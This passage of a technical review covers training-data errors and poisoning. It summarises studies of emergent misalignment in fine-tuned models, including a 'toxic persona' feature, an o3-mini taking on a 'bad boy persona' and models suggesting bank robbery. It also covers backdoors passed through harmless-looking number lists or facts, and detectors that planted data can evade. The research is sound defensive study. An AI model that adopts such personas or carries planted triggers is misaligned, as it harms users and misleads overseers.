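If training on popular forum answers also worsens a model's behaviour on other subjects, then some of the harm has nothing to do with mistakes. Training on short, blunt posts might weaken the careful manner that a chat model learned earlier. The extra harm from the downvoted answers could come from their errors, but people also downvote answers for being rude, lazy or off the point, so a dataset of unpopular answers is not the same as a dataset of honest mistakes.

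A better test would use mistakes made by people who were trying to be right. Researchers could collect pharmacists' wrong answers from an exam on drug doses, then ask other pharmacists to write deliberately misleading answers to the same questions. They would match the two sets for the size of the errors and how often the dose was too high, and add a third set of correct answers. One model would edit all three sets into a similar style but keep any doubts and calculations, since those may show that a writer was trying to be right. The researchers would then train models on each set, mixed with correct answers in several proportions, and test them on unrelated questions, both plain and worded like the training data.

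If the deliberate errors changed a model's behaviour on other subjects more than the honest ones did, that would support the idea that apparent intent matters. If the two sets did equal harm, consistent wrongness might be enough to cause the change. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, so the evidence on whether ordinary mistakes cause emergent misalignment is weak either way.

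### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, or personas, from its pretraining text, including villains, cheats and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can strengthen one of these personas, because that single change makes all 6,000 answers more likely. The persona's other habits then appear on other subjects, which is how training on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest bank robbery.

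The researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components called features. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 that had changed in a promising way. They then tested what each one did by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity, or removing it, while the model is writing.

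The feature with the strongest effect activated on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned models made them behave better. It also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and those models gave more absurd answers.

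Another experiment suggests that the models weren't simply copying the tone of GPT-4o's wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by scoring its own answers and giving high scores to bad ones. A score carries much less information than a page of text, yet misalignment still spread. In its reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

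Steering shows that the feature can produce bad behaviour, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning works mainly through that feature. "Persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate the feature, and it doesn't require assuming that the model has decided to behave badly.

### The similarity explanation

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that talk of evil personas obscures a simpler explanation. They argue that misalignment spreads most to the questions most like the training data, as one would expect of anything a model learns.

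Before training the model on bad examples, Li and colleagues measured how closely 822 test prompts resembled the training prompts inside the model. Each prompt produces a pattern of internal activity, a long list of numbers. They averaged the patterns for the training prompts and calculated how far each test prompt's pattern was from that average. They then fine-tuned the model, and another model graded the harmfulness of its new answers from 0 to 100.

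Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between an answer's harmfulness and its prompt's distance from the training data was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less harmful as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. But Li and colleagues calculated these correlations from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Distance would be less successful at predicting how harmful the answer to a single question will be.

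The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returned the same advice, and turned insecure code into programming tips. On average, changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5%. This may partly explain why insecure code has a weaker effect than bad advice on conversational test questions.

Earlier research had found that models trained on different bad datasets change internally in much the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this only for datasets that share a conversational format. In one case, they removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead reduced misalignment to 1.3%.

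Li and colleagues' most direct argument against personas compares fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil. The fine-tuned models behaved worse near the training data and better far from it. The instructed models didn't show this pattern overall, as their average correlation was close to zero. But one of the four, an open model called Olmo, had a correlation of −0.66 when told to be evil and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the difference between the two methods is less clear than Li and colleagues suggest.

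These results are evidence against a complete change of character that shows equally in every answer. They are consistent with a character that appears more readily in some contexts than in others, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their experiments. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides some support for this view. When a model learned to cheat while playing a character called "Competitor", the cheating stayed largely within that role. When the researchers first trained the character to write as the model normally does and then taught it to cheat, their measure of how well the role contained the cheating fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

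Similarity also doesn't explain why the insecure dataset causes broad misalignment and the secure one doesn't. Both contain the same requests, so the average pattern for the requests is the same, and a given test question is equally far from each dataset. Distance can help predict which questions the training will affect, but the effect itself depends on the answers in the dataset. The two explanations are therefore more compatible than the title of Li and colleagues' paper implies.

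### How closely the broad effect follows the narrow one

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training partly predicts its answer afterwards. This activity accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in their scores. Fine-tuning moved the model's activity on test and training questions in much the same directions.

Models that fitted the bad examples better usually behaved worse on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for speeding up and slowing down training, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad harm. On more than 200 test questions, the largest advantage they found for any schedule was about two to five points out of 100.

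Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, put this relationship into a formula. Let p be the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and q the share on another subject. The formula uses the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, approximately,

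Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where α and β depend on the two subjects. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, a single line fitted five models well, across many training settings. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the harm on other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of the original behaviour.

Training only some of the model's layers did change the slope, β. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases and 98% of the medical answers were unsafe, about 60% of the do-it-yourself answers would be unsafe with the steeper slope and about 40% with the shallower one.

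The line is less reliable for models the researchers didn't use to fit it, where it typically explained about two thirds of the variation for unsafe advice. Excessive flattery also spread almost completely to other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses data attribution to rank training examples. One selection of 5% of the bad data produced up to 60% misalignment, while another of the same size produced only 20%.

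### Traits in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the examples, unlike in the experiments above. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats. The teacher then responds to requests unrelated to cats, for example by continuing a sequence of numbers. The researchers train a second model, the student, on these responses and ask it about its favourite animal.

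A student model can be trained on thousands of number lists, such as "845, 778, 982", generated by a teacher model that has a particular preference. Researchers filter out anything that refers to the preference, yet the student sometimes picks it up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training on lists from a teacher that preferred cats.

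The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student come from the same original model, which suggests how it works. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research in which telling the teacher to love cats had nearly the same effect as adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a technique called steering. The pattern presumably also slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. A student built in the same way can reproduce those choices by acquiring a similar pattern, which also changes what it says about cats. In a differently built model, the same numbers would have no particular connection with animals.

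Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model instead of the whole model. This explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

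A teacher model can pass a harmless trait, such as a love of cats, to a student model through lists of numbers, and it can pass on a backdoor in the same way. These lists are also hard to classify. They are accurate as far as they go and show no trait that a person could recognise, yet they can pass one on to a particular model.

Subliminal learning also complicates the research on wrong advice. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write wrong answers and then trained GPT-4o on them, so some of the misalignment might have come from hidden patterns in the wording rather than from the bad advice. Zhang and colleagues included human answers partly to avoid this problem. The experiment that rewarded o3-mini for its own bad answers suggests that hidden patterns are not the whole explanation, since no separate teacher model wrote the text.

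### Harmless facts that add up

Ordinary facts can also cause a broad shift in behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that fitted the life of Adolf Hitler, along with about 3,000 unrelated examples. No single answer was harmful or identified him. One, for example, named Wagner as a favourite composer, as many people would.

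All 90 training questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues found that when prompts asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the general test questions were misaligned. Without the format, it said it was ChatGPT and behaved normally. The simplest way to fit all 90 answers was apparently to imitate Hitler, the one person they all matched, and the model took on his opinions too. This is some of the best evidence for the persona explanation, because the training examples contained no bad conduct for the model to extend.

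Even training on examples of odd tastes can make a model misaligned. Li and colleagues saw this with a dataset in which an assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The change inside the models closely resembled the one produced by training on bad medical advice.

Narrow examples can also change a model's behaviour in ways that aren't malicious. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then began to answer questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

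A fact-checker who saw only the Wagner answer would have no reason to remove it, and the old bird names were correct when naturalists used them. A developer could innocently collect such names from old field guides. A scanned guide's date and style explain why the names are old, much as the teacher's request explains the insecure code. In the experiment, however, the assistant gave the names as its own answers, with nothing to show that they came from another time.

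## How are innocent errors found and corrected?

Most methods for finding innocent errors look for labels that disagree with what the rest of the data predicts. They work well when errors are scattered at random, but people's real mistakes are harder to find. In a 2026 audit of scanned documents, a standard method missed more than three quarters of the wrong labels, and about half of the labels it flagged as wrong were actually correct. Language models and trusted reference data can help because they are independent of the dataset being checked. All of these methods can also discard correct but unusual examples.

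### Ignoring the examples that fit badly

Networks usually memorise isolated wrong labels late in training, so those labels have a higher loss for a while. Small-loss selection uses this delay. At each training step, the network computes the loss on every example in the batch and learns only from those with the lowest loss. If a developer thinks 20% of the labels are wrong, the network learns from about 102 examples in a batch of 128.

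A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. If it already classifies front views of trucks as cars, the correctly labeled trucks have high loss, so it leaves them out of training and becomes more confident in the mistake. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reduced this problem by training two networks from different random starting points. Each network selects the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on. The two networks make partly different mistakes, so one can often avoid learning an error that the other let through. Both train on every example at first, then skip a growing share of each batch over the first ten passes through the data.

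Han and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with artificial errors and compared it with a version of MentorNet in which one network selects examples for itself.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread evenly over the other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread evenly over the other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all moved to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

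These tests gave co-teaching the true error rate, which a developer would have to estimate, and accuracy can depend heavily on that estimate. On handwritten digits with 45% of the labels moved to one other class, ignoring 45% of each batch gave an accuracy of 87.6%. Ignoring about 56% raised accuracy to 97.9%, but ignoring about 68% lowered it to 69.5%, probably because too few examples remained.

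Small-loss selection also works only if the network is already good enough for a low loss to indicate a correct label. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) found it more stable to train both networks normally first, with a technique meant to limit memorisation, and then start co-teaching.

### Confident learning, step by step

Unlike small-loss selection, confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) gives the developer a list of errors to check. It needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with almost any classifier.

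The predictions have to be out-of-sample, meaning that the model didn't train on the examples whose labels it predicts. Otherwise it might have memorised a wrong label and would repeat it. The usual solution is to split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the labels in the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction.

The method then sets a confidence threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model assigns to that class on examples labeled with it. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog. The model is typically less confident about dogs, so the method requires a lower probability to count an image as a dog.

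| Recorded label | Predicted probability of cat | Predicted probability of dog | What the method concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | Probably a dog |
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | Nothing, since neither threshold is met |
| Cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | Probably a cat |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.25 | Nothing, since neither threshold is met |

A simpler rule that flags every disagreement would also flag the images in the second and fourth rows. The thresholds also leave some room for error in the model's probabilities, so the method would still have flagged the first image if its dog probability had been only 0.7. With more classes, an image can meet several thresholds, and the method then chooses the class with the highest probability.

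Counting the results gives an estimate of how often each kind of mistake occurs. For example, a dataset might have 500 images labeled "cat" and 500 labeled "dog". Of those labeled "cat", the method classifies 360 as cats and 40 as dogs, and leaves 100 unclassified. Assuming that the unclassified images divide in the same proportions gives 450 cats and 50 dogs. Of those labeled "dog", the method classifies 380 as dogs and 20 as cats, which the same scaling turns into 475 and 25. The estimate is therefore 75 wrong labels in 1,000, although the basic version of the method flags only the 60 it counted directly.

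Removing the flagged images removes more dogs than cats, because more dogs were mislabeled. To compensate, training gives each remaining dog image a weight of 525/475, or about 1.11, because the method estimates that 525 images show dogs and 475 of those are labeled correctly. Each remaining cat image gets a weight of about 1.06.

A method's precision is the share of the labels it flags that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong labels that it flags. On CIFAR-10 with artificial errors, confident learning had a precision of 67% to 78% and a recall of 84% to 91%. In the case with the lowest precision, 10,000 of the 50,000 labels were wrong. The method found about 8,600 of them but also flagged about 4,200 correct labels.

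Northcutt and colleagues removed the flagged images and then trained a network that reached 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for co-teaching and 78% for ordinary training. They were testing their own method, and the affected images were again random within each class, as the method's theory assumes.

Real data gave less precise results. People checked 500 of the images that confident learning had flagged in ImageNet and confirmed a problem in 58%. Some of these problems concerned the classes rather than the labels. For example, the method estimated that 645 images labeled "projectile" showed missiles and 433 labeled "missile" showed projectiles, which suggests that the categories overlap, a problem that relabeling single images would not fix.

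Correct but unusual examples also looked like errors. In a collection of Amazon reviews, the method flagged a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" and proposed five stars. The classifier had averaged the words and missed the sarcasm. A better language model might have classified this review correctly, but any model will probably misjudge kinds of writing that are rare in its training data.

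### Correcting the loss without finding the errors

A developer who knows how often each class turns into another can train on all the labels and allow for the errors in the loss. This is called loss correction. It uses the transition matrix T, where T(i, j) is the chance that class i gets the label j. If the network gives class i a probability p(i), the chance that the recorded label is j is

Σᵢ p(i) T(i, j)

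The loss then compares this figure with the recorded label, instead of comparing the network's answer with it directly.

Suppose 20% of dog images are labeled "cat" and no cat images are labeled "dog". The network gives an image a 90% probability of showing a dog, but the image is labeled "cat". In ordinary training, the probability of that label is 0.1, so the loss is 2.3. The correction includes the chance that a dog is mislabeled, which raises the probability of the label to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and lowers the loss to about 1.3. The network still learns from the image, but the label changes its prediction less.

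Loss correction had the highest accuracy, 84.6%, of the methods that Han and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one other class, its accuracy was 6.6%, worse than guessing. The method relies on a matrix of how often each class is labeled as another. It had to estimate that matrix with a network trained on the same bad labels, and that network had largely failed. Even a perfect matrix would miss errors that depend on the input, such as front views of trucks being mislabeled more often than side views.

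### Why people's real mistakes are harder to find

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides an unusually thorough test of confident learning on real errors. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted.

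The researchers then applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages, using eleven models. Human reviewers had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of these pages, while the method's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. Its precision was 40% to 57%, and its recall was 10% to 23%. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label had a higher recall, 23% to 38%, with similar precision.

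The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors. Many of the errors followed a pattern, and a more accurate model is better at learning patterns, including patterns of mislabeling. For example, 84% of the pages that the reviewers moved from "letter" to another type were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labeled "letter" learns to classify such pages as letters, so it doesn't flag the label as an error.

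Splitting the data doesn't help in this case, because the same mistake occurs in every part. Near-duplicates may have made the problem worse, since about 35% of the test pages had one among the training pages, and a model could have learned a page's wrong label from its copy.

The original collection came without definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write them. Different definitions might therefore allow some of the labels they counted as errors. About half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the 16 categories, and others fit two. But confident learning found mislabeled pages with a clear correct label only slightly more often than the rest, so vague categories are not the main reason for its low recall.

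Tools for other kinds of data have similar trouble. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several that look for errors in the outlines people draw around objects in photographs. Larger, more obvious errors were easier to find, but most of the tools still had low precision. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trained a detector on errors the researchers had introduced themselves. The detector found real errors in five image datasets, though this type probably works best on mistakes someone has thought to imitate.

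### What annotators' disagreements reveal

When several people label the same examples, their disagreements provide evidence of errors that one label per example would not reveal. Dawid and Skene (1979), writing about errors in patient records, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers.

Their method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that the annotator will choose each answer for each true class. It usually starts with guesses at the true answers, for instance from a majority vote. It estimates the matrices by comparing each annotator's answers with these guesses, uses the matrices to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2018) notes that this procedure finds only a locally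 best solution, so poor initial guesses can lead to a poor result.

The probability that the true class is c is proportional to

π(c) × h₁(a₁ | c) × h₂(a₂ | c) × …

where π(c) is how common the class is and h₁(a₁ | c) is the probability that the first annotator gives the answer a₁ when the truth is c. Suppose safe and unsafe drugs are equally common. One pharmacist is right 90% of the time, and two students are each right 60% of the time. If the pharmacist calls a drug unsafe and both students call it safe, a majority vote says "safe". The formula compares 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for unsafe with 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for safe, so the drug is unsafe with a probability of 80%.

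The full matrix also lets the method use labels from an annotator who is consistently wrong. Someone who always swaps lions and leopards is as informative as someone who never does, once the method has learned the habit by comparing their labels with those of other annotators.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the annotators make their errors independently, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly. If most annotators mistake the same front views of trucks for cars, their agreement raises their estimated reliability and lowers that of anyone who labeled the trucks correctly. Colluding annotators could produce the same result on purpose.

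Real disagreement among annotators causes a related problem. Most annotators may find a message rude while speakers of a minority dialect find it ordinary. Dawid and Skene's method assumes one true answer, so it could rate the dialect speakers as unreliable even though they are the ones who understand the message. A developer can avoid this by keeping all the votes and training the model to predict how they are split.

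### Language models as label checkers

A language model can judge a label without training on the dataset, so it doesn't automatically learn the dataset's mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four differently worded prompts to ask four models whether one text was factually consistent with another. They averaged the models' probabilities and compared the result with the recorded labels in four datasets.

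The models' predictions differed from 18% to 39% of the labels. Two of the researchers reviewed those examples without seeing the recorded label or the prediction, and judged the label wrong in 28% to 62% of them, depending on the dataset. Where the models were more than 95% confident, they judged the label wrong over two thirds of the time. But the researchers didn't recheck labels that matched the predictions, so we can't tell from this study how many errors the models missed.

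*Adjudicator* (2025) does measure this, on 1,000 product listings of which half had the wrong category.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One language model | 66% | 38% |
| Several language models working together | 85% | 45% |
| The same group with a knowledge graph | 100% | 98% |

A knowledge graph is a structured record of facts, here about how categories relate to each other. It helped the system catch all 485 errors that confused clearly different categories, but only 3 of the 15 that confused closely related ones. The test sorted errors into these two types by the categories' positions in a category tree, which may resemble the information in the graph, so errors in other subjects could be harder to catch.

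The precision figures also depend on half the labels being wrong. The single model flagged about 20% of the correct labels. In a dataset of 1,000 listings with only 5% of the labels wrong, it would catch 19 of the 50 errors and wrongly flag about 186 correct labels, for a precision of 9%.

For this reason, language models may be more useful for deciding what people should check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used them to find the most suspicious examples in two datasets of logic problems and sent these to human reviewers. *Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a collection of car adverts, used a language model to check the annotators. Two of the 44 annotators agreed with the model far less often than people agreed with each other, but one had labeled only six records and the other only 24. A manual review then showed that they had misunderstood the task. One had linked the word "Alarm"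 to a power socket and a steering wheel.

Using several language models doesn't guarantee independent answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two models' answers using Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that their errors are independent. Two models that learned from similar web text may well make the same mistakes. The calculation did start from 400 human labels, which gives it some outside evidence about which model is more reliable.

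### Cleaning text that has no labels

Most of a language model's training text has no labels to check, so developers judge whole pages. Deduplication removes repeated pages, so that copies don't give an error extra weight. A program can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page, and near copies by counting the word sequences that two pages share. Comparing every pair in a large corpus would take too long, so developers usually use a fast method to find likely pairs and a more accurate one to check them.

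Larson and Leach used a program to find scanned test pages that matched pages in the training set. For each test page, it found the ten most similar training pages, then compared the text and visual details. On 1,472 pairs that Larson and Leach had judged by hand, the program found 83% of the matches and reported no false ones. They had tuned it on the same pairs, so it might do slightly worse on others.

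Deduplication doesn't check whether a page is correct, and it misses errors that spread through otherwise different texts, such as "vegetative electron microscopy". It can also remove important information. Larson and Leach counted two copies of a form as duplicates even if people had filled them in differently, which makes sense for sorting pages by type. Applied to drug leaflets, the same rule could treat two pages that differ only in the dose as duplicates and keep the one with the wrong dose.

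Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish text from trusted sources, such as encyclopaedias, from ordinary web pages, then drop the pages that least resemble the trusted text. But the classifier measures style more than truth. A well-written leaflet that wrongly says 500 mg would pass, while accurate advice in a minority dialect might fail because few of the trusted sources use that dialect. The resulting model would then be trained on even less text in that dialect. Developers can limit this damage by checking what the filter removes from each dialect and setting separate cutoffs.

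Fact checks test the claims themselves. For a page about a drug, a program could extract the name, dose and type of patient, then compare them with an official register. This would catch the 500 mg error no matter how many pages repeated it. But it would also flag an accurate report about a rare patient who needs 500 mg, unless the register lists the exception. The program also can't check claims that the register doesn't cover.

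### Removing, relabeling, down-weighting or keeping an example

Removing flagged examples is simple, and it works best when there is plenty of similar data. Northcutt and colleagues removed about a quarter of a million Amazon reviews and raised a classifier's accuracy from 84% to 90%. But they had deliberately filled this training set with reviews their methods had flagged as mislabeled, so an ordinary collection would probably gain less. The improvement on ImageNet was only moderate. Removal can also do harm when errors are random. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels hurt a network more than gaining wrong ones.

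Relabeling keeps the example, but an automatic correction can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Judging by the results for RVL-CDIP, about 50 of every 100 pages flagged by confident learning would already have the right label, and changing those would create about 50 errors. Most of the other 50 have no single correct category, so the model's suggestions would repair only about ten. A person should therefore confirm each change unless the checker is very precise.

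When their language models confidently predicted a different answer from the training label, Nahum and colleagues either removed the label or switched it to the opposite answer. This improved the resulting models by up to 4%. The task had only two possible answers, so a wrong label had only one possible correction.

Down-weighting suits cases that the evidence doesn't settle. An example with a weight of 0.3 has less influence than a normal one, but the model still learns something from it if it is rare but correct. Dawid and Skene's probabilities can serve as weights, so the drug in the earlier example would count as 80% unsafe and 20% safe. Co-teaching is also less final than removal, because it repeats the selection each time an example comes up, so a skipped example can be used later.

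It is best to keep a suspicious example when it is the only evidence about its subject and nobody has found a reason to think it is wrong. Every model may flag a page about an obscure disease as unusual simply because no other page covers that disease. If the decision matters, it is better to have an expert check that page than one of a hundred doubtful photographs of trucks.

### When the errors agree with each other

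All these methods rely on errors being uncoordinated. Co-teaching needs two networks that don't learn the same false pattern, confident learning needs a model whose training labels are mostly right, and Dawid and Skene's method needs annotators who make mistakes independently. An outside checker also fails if it shares the dataset's mistakes, as a language model might if it had learned the same medical myth.

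A method that finds innocent errors can also find some malicious ones. In *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, Müller (2022) uses the same method to find wrong labels caused by carelessness and by an adversary who changes labels at random, because both leave scattered errors. He develops separate defences against an adversary who chooses which examples to change.

Innocent errors can break the assumption too. If a faulty script turns "50.0 mg" into "500 mg" on a hundred leaflets about one drug and misses one other, the model learns that the dose is 500 mg. The correct leaflet then has the highest loss, so a developer who removes the worst-fitting examples will delete it.

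## Can planted data be recognised from the data alone?

Nobody can recognise planted data without assuming something about what attacks or clean data look like. Several detectors based on reasonable assumptions remove well-known attacks from image datasets almost completely. But each one fails when an attack doesn't fit its assumption, and tools that remove innocent errors can leave an attack in place. A language model's corpus may contain a few hundred planted documents among many millions of clean ones, so even a very accurate detector could wrongly flag about 400 clean documents for each planted one it finds.

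### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Most detectors treat planted examples as outliers. This approach comes from robust statistics, where an analyst knows roughly how honest data are distributed and can pick out values that don't fit. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that it doesn't work for photographs, because nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. Without one, a trigger is another feature of the data, like a background or a cat's ears.

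Two demonstrations on ImageNet illustrate the point. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the correct labels unchanged. Cats in hats are rare but plausible. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to classify it as a cat, so the hat worked as a trigger. To flag the planted pictures, a detector would need a criterion that didn't apply equally to genuine photographs of cats in hats.

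The second demonstration used an unmodified training set. Pasting a small tennis ball into a picture of a fish made a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet images label the picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. The tennis ball is a weaker example than the hat, because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball and the model's label is therefore partly right.

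Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched ImageNet systematically for natural triggers. They looked for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance links. They report that the remaining patterns change models' answers in predictable ways and work on models with different architectures. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) similarly reports that patterns built to fool three ImageNet models also fooled others. The models shared their training data, so the data are a likely source of the weakness.

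Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for objects that often appear beside other objects in public photo collections. For example, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles and skateboards, and chain-link fences appear with tigers and baseball players. These objects became triggers only after the researchers gave all the pictures that contained them the same wrong label. Models trained on the relabeled sets from one collection gave the chosen wrong answer for 68% of pictures with the trigger object, compared with 0% for models trained without the relabeling. An attacker therefore doesn't need to alter any photographs, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary dataset already contains such a backdoor.

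### What the argument proves

Planted data can be identical to data containing an innocent error. A classifier might treat a cookie notice as a sign of a safe drug because most leaflets for safe drugs carry one. An attacker could produce exactly the same collection by adding the notice to those leaflets on purpose. Any procedure that reads only the files would have to give the same answer in both cases. An investigator could still judge which history was more likely, but only by using outside knowledge, such as how common cookie notices are.

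Khaddaj and colleagues argue that triggers and natural features are indistinguishable, and illustrate this with the hat and the tennis ball, but they don't prove it as a general theorem. Their theorems are about their own detection method and hold only under stated assumptions.

The claim is also compatible with useful detectors. Some triggers look natural, as the hat does, but others don't. If 750 unrelated photographs have the same red square in the same corner, someone has almost certainly edited them, because cameras don't produce such squares. This inference relies on an assumption about clean photographs, but a very safe one. Detectors differ in the assumptions they rely on and in how easily an attack can break those assumptions.

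### Planted examples that stand apart inside the model

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that planted examples form a separate group in a network's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes for each image. The group may be invisible in the pixels themselves. But a network that has learned a backdoor relies heavily on the trigger, so the trigger has a large effect on these numbers. The method works as follows:

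1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label and subtract their average representation from each.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on what remains.

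The developer has to set an upper limit on the number of planted examples, and the method deletes one and a half times that many from each class.

In one test on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 cat pictures, each with a small mark and the label "horse", to the 5,000 real horses. A network trained on this data classified 99.8% of marked cats as horses. Their method removed all 250 planted pictures, and the retrained network made the same mistake on 1.0% of marked cats, close to the 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In another test, the method missed 57 of the 250 planted pictures, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working.

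The method comes with a guarantee if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the share of planted examples, D the distance between the average planted example and the average clean one, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The condition is

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

When it holds, some cutoff on the score misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. D has to be at least 7.7σ if 10% of the examples are planted and at least 24.5σ if 1% are, so a smaller attack has to stand out more for the guarantee to apply. Even then, if 100 of 10,000 examples are planted, up to 1% of the clean examples may be flagged too, which is nearly as many as were planted.

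Activation clustering makes the same assumption. It divides the representations for each label into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious.

Both methods have trouble when the planted images don't form a separate group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, including 100 planted images with correct labels. The researchers specified which class to examine and let the method flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the planted ones.

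Finding most of the planted images may not be enough either. Wenger and colleagues report that spectral signatures flagged about 65% of their relabeled images, but deleting the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4%. At the 20% poisoning rate used in their main experiments, the missed images would make up about 7% of the original data.

*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that triggers are fragile. The method adds noise to each image, then restores it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. If a bird with a trigger is labeled "airplane", the restored image is likely to show the bird without the trigger, and the poisoned network's answer changes from "airplane" to "bird". The method treats images whose answers change as suspect. The paper reports detection rates on CIFAR-10 that are 37 to 57 percentage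 points higher than those of four earlier methods. The approach would probably do worse if the trigger were a hat on a cat, because the diffusion model might restore both. It may also miss correctly labeled poison, because removing the trigger might not change the network's answer.

### Planted examples that the model learns too fast

A network can fit all the images with a shared trigger by learning one simple rule, so it usually learns them quickly. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used this to build a defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They first tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In every case the average loss on planted images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

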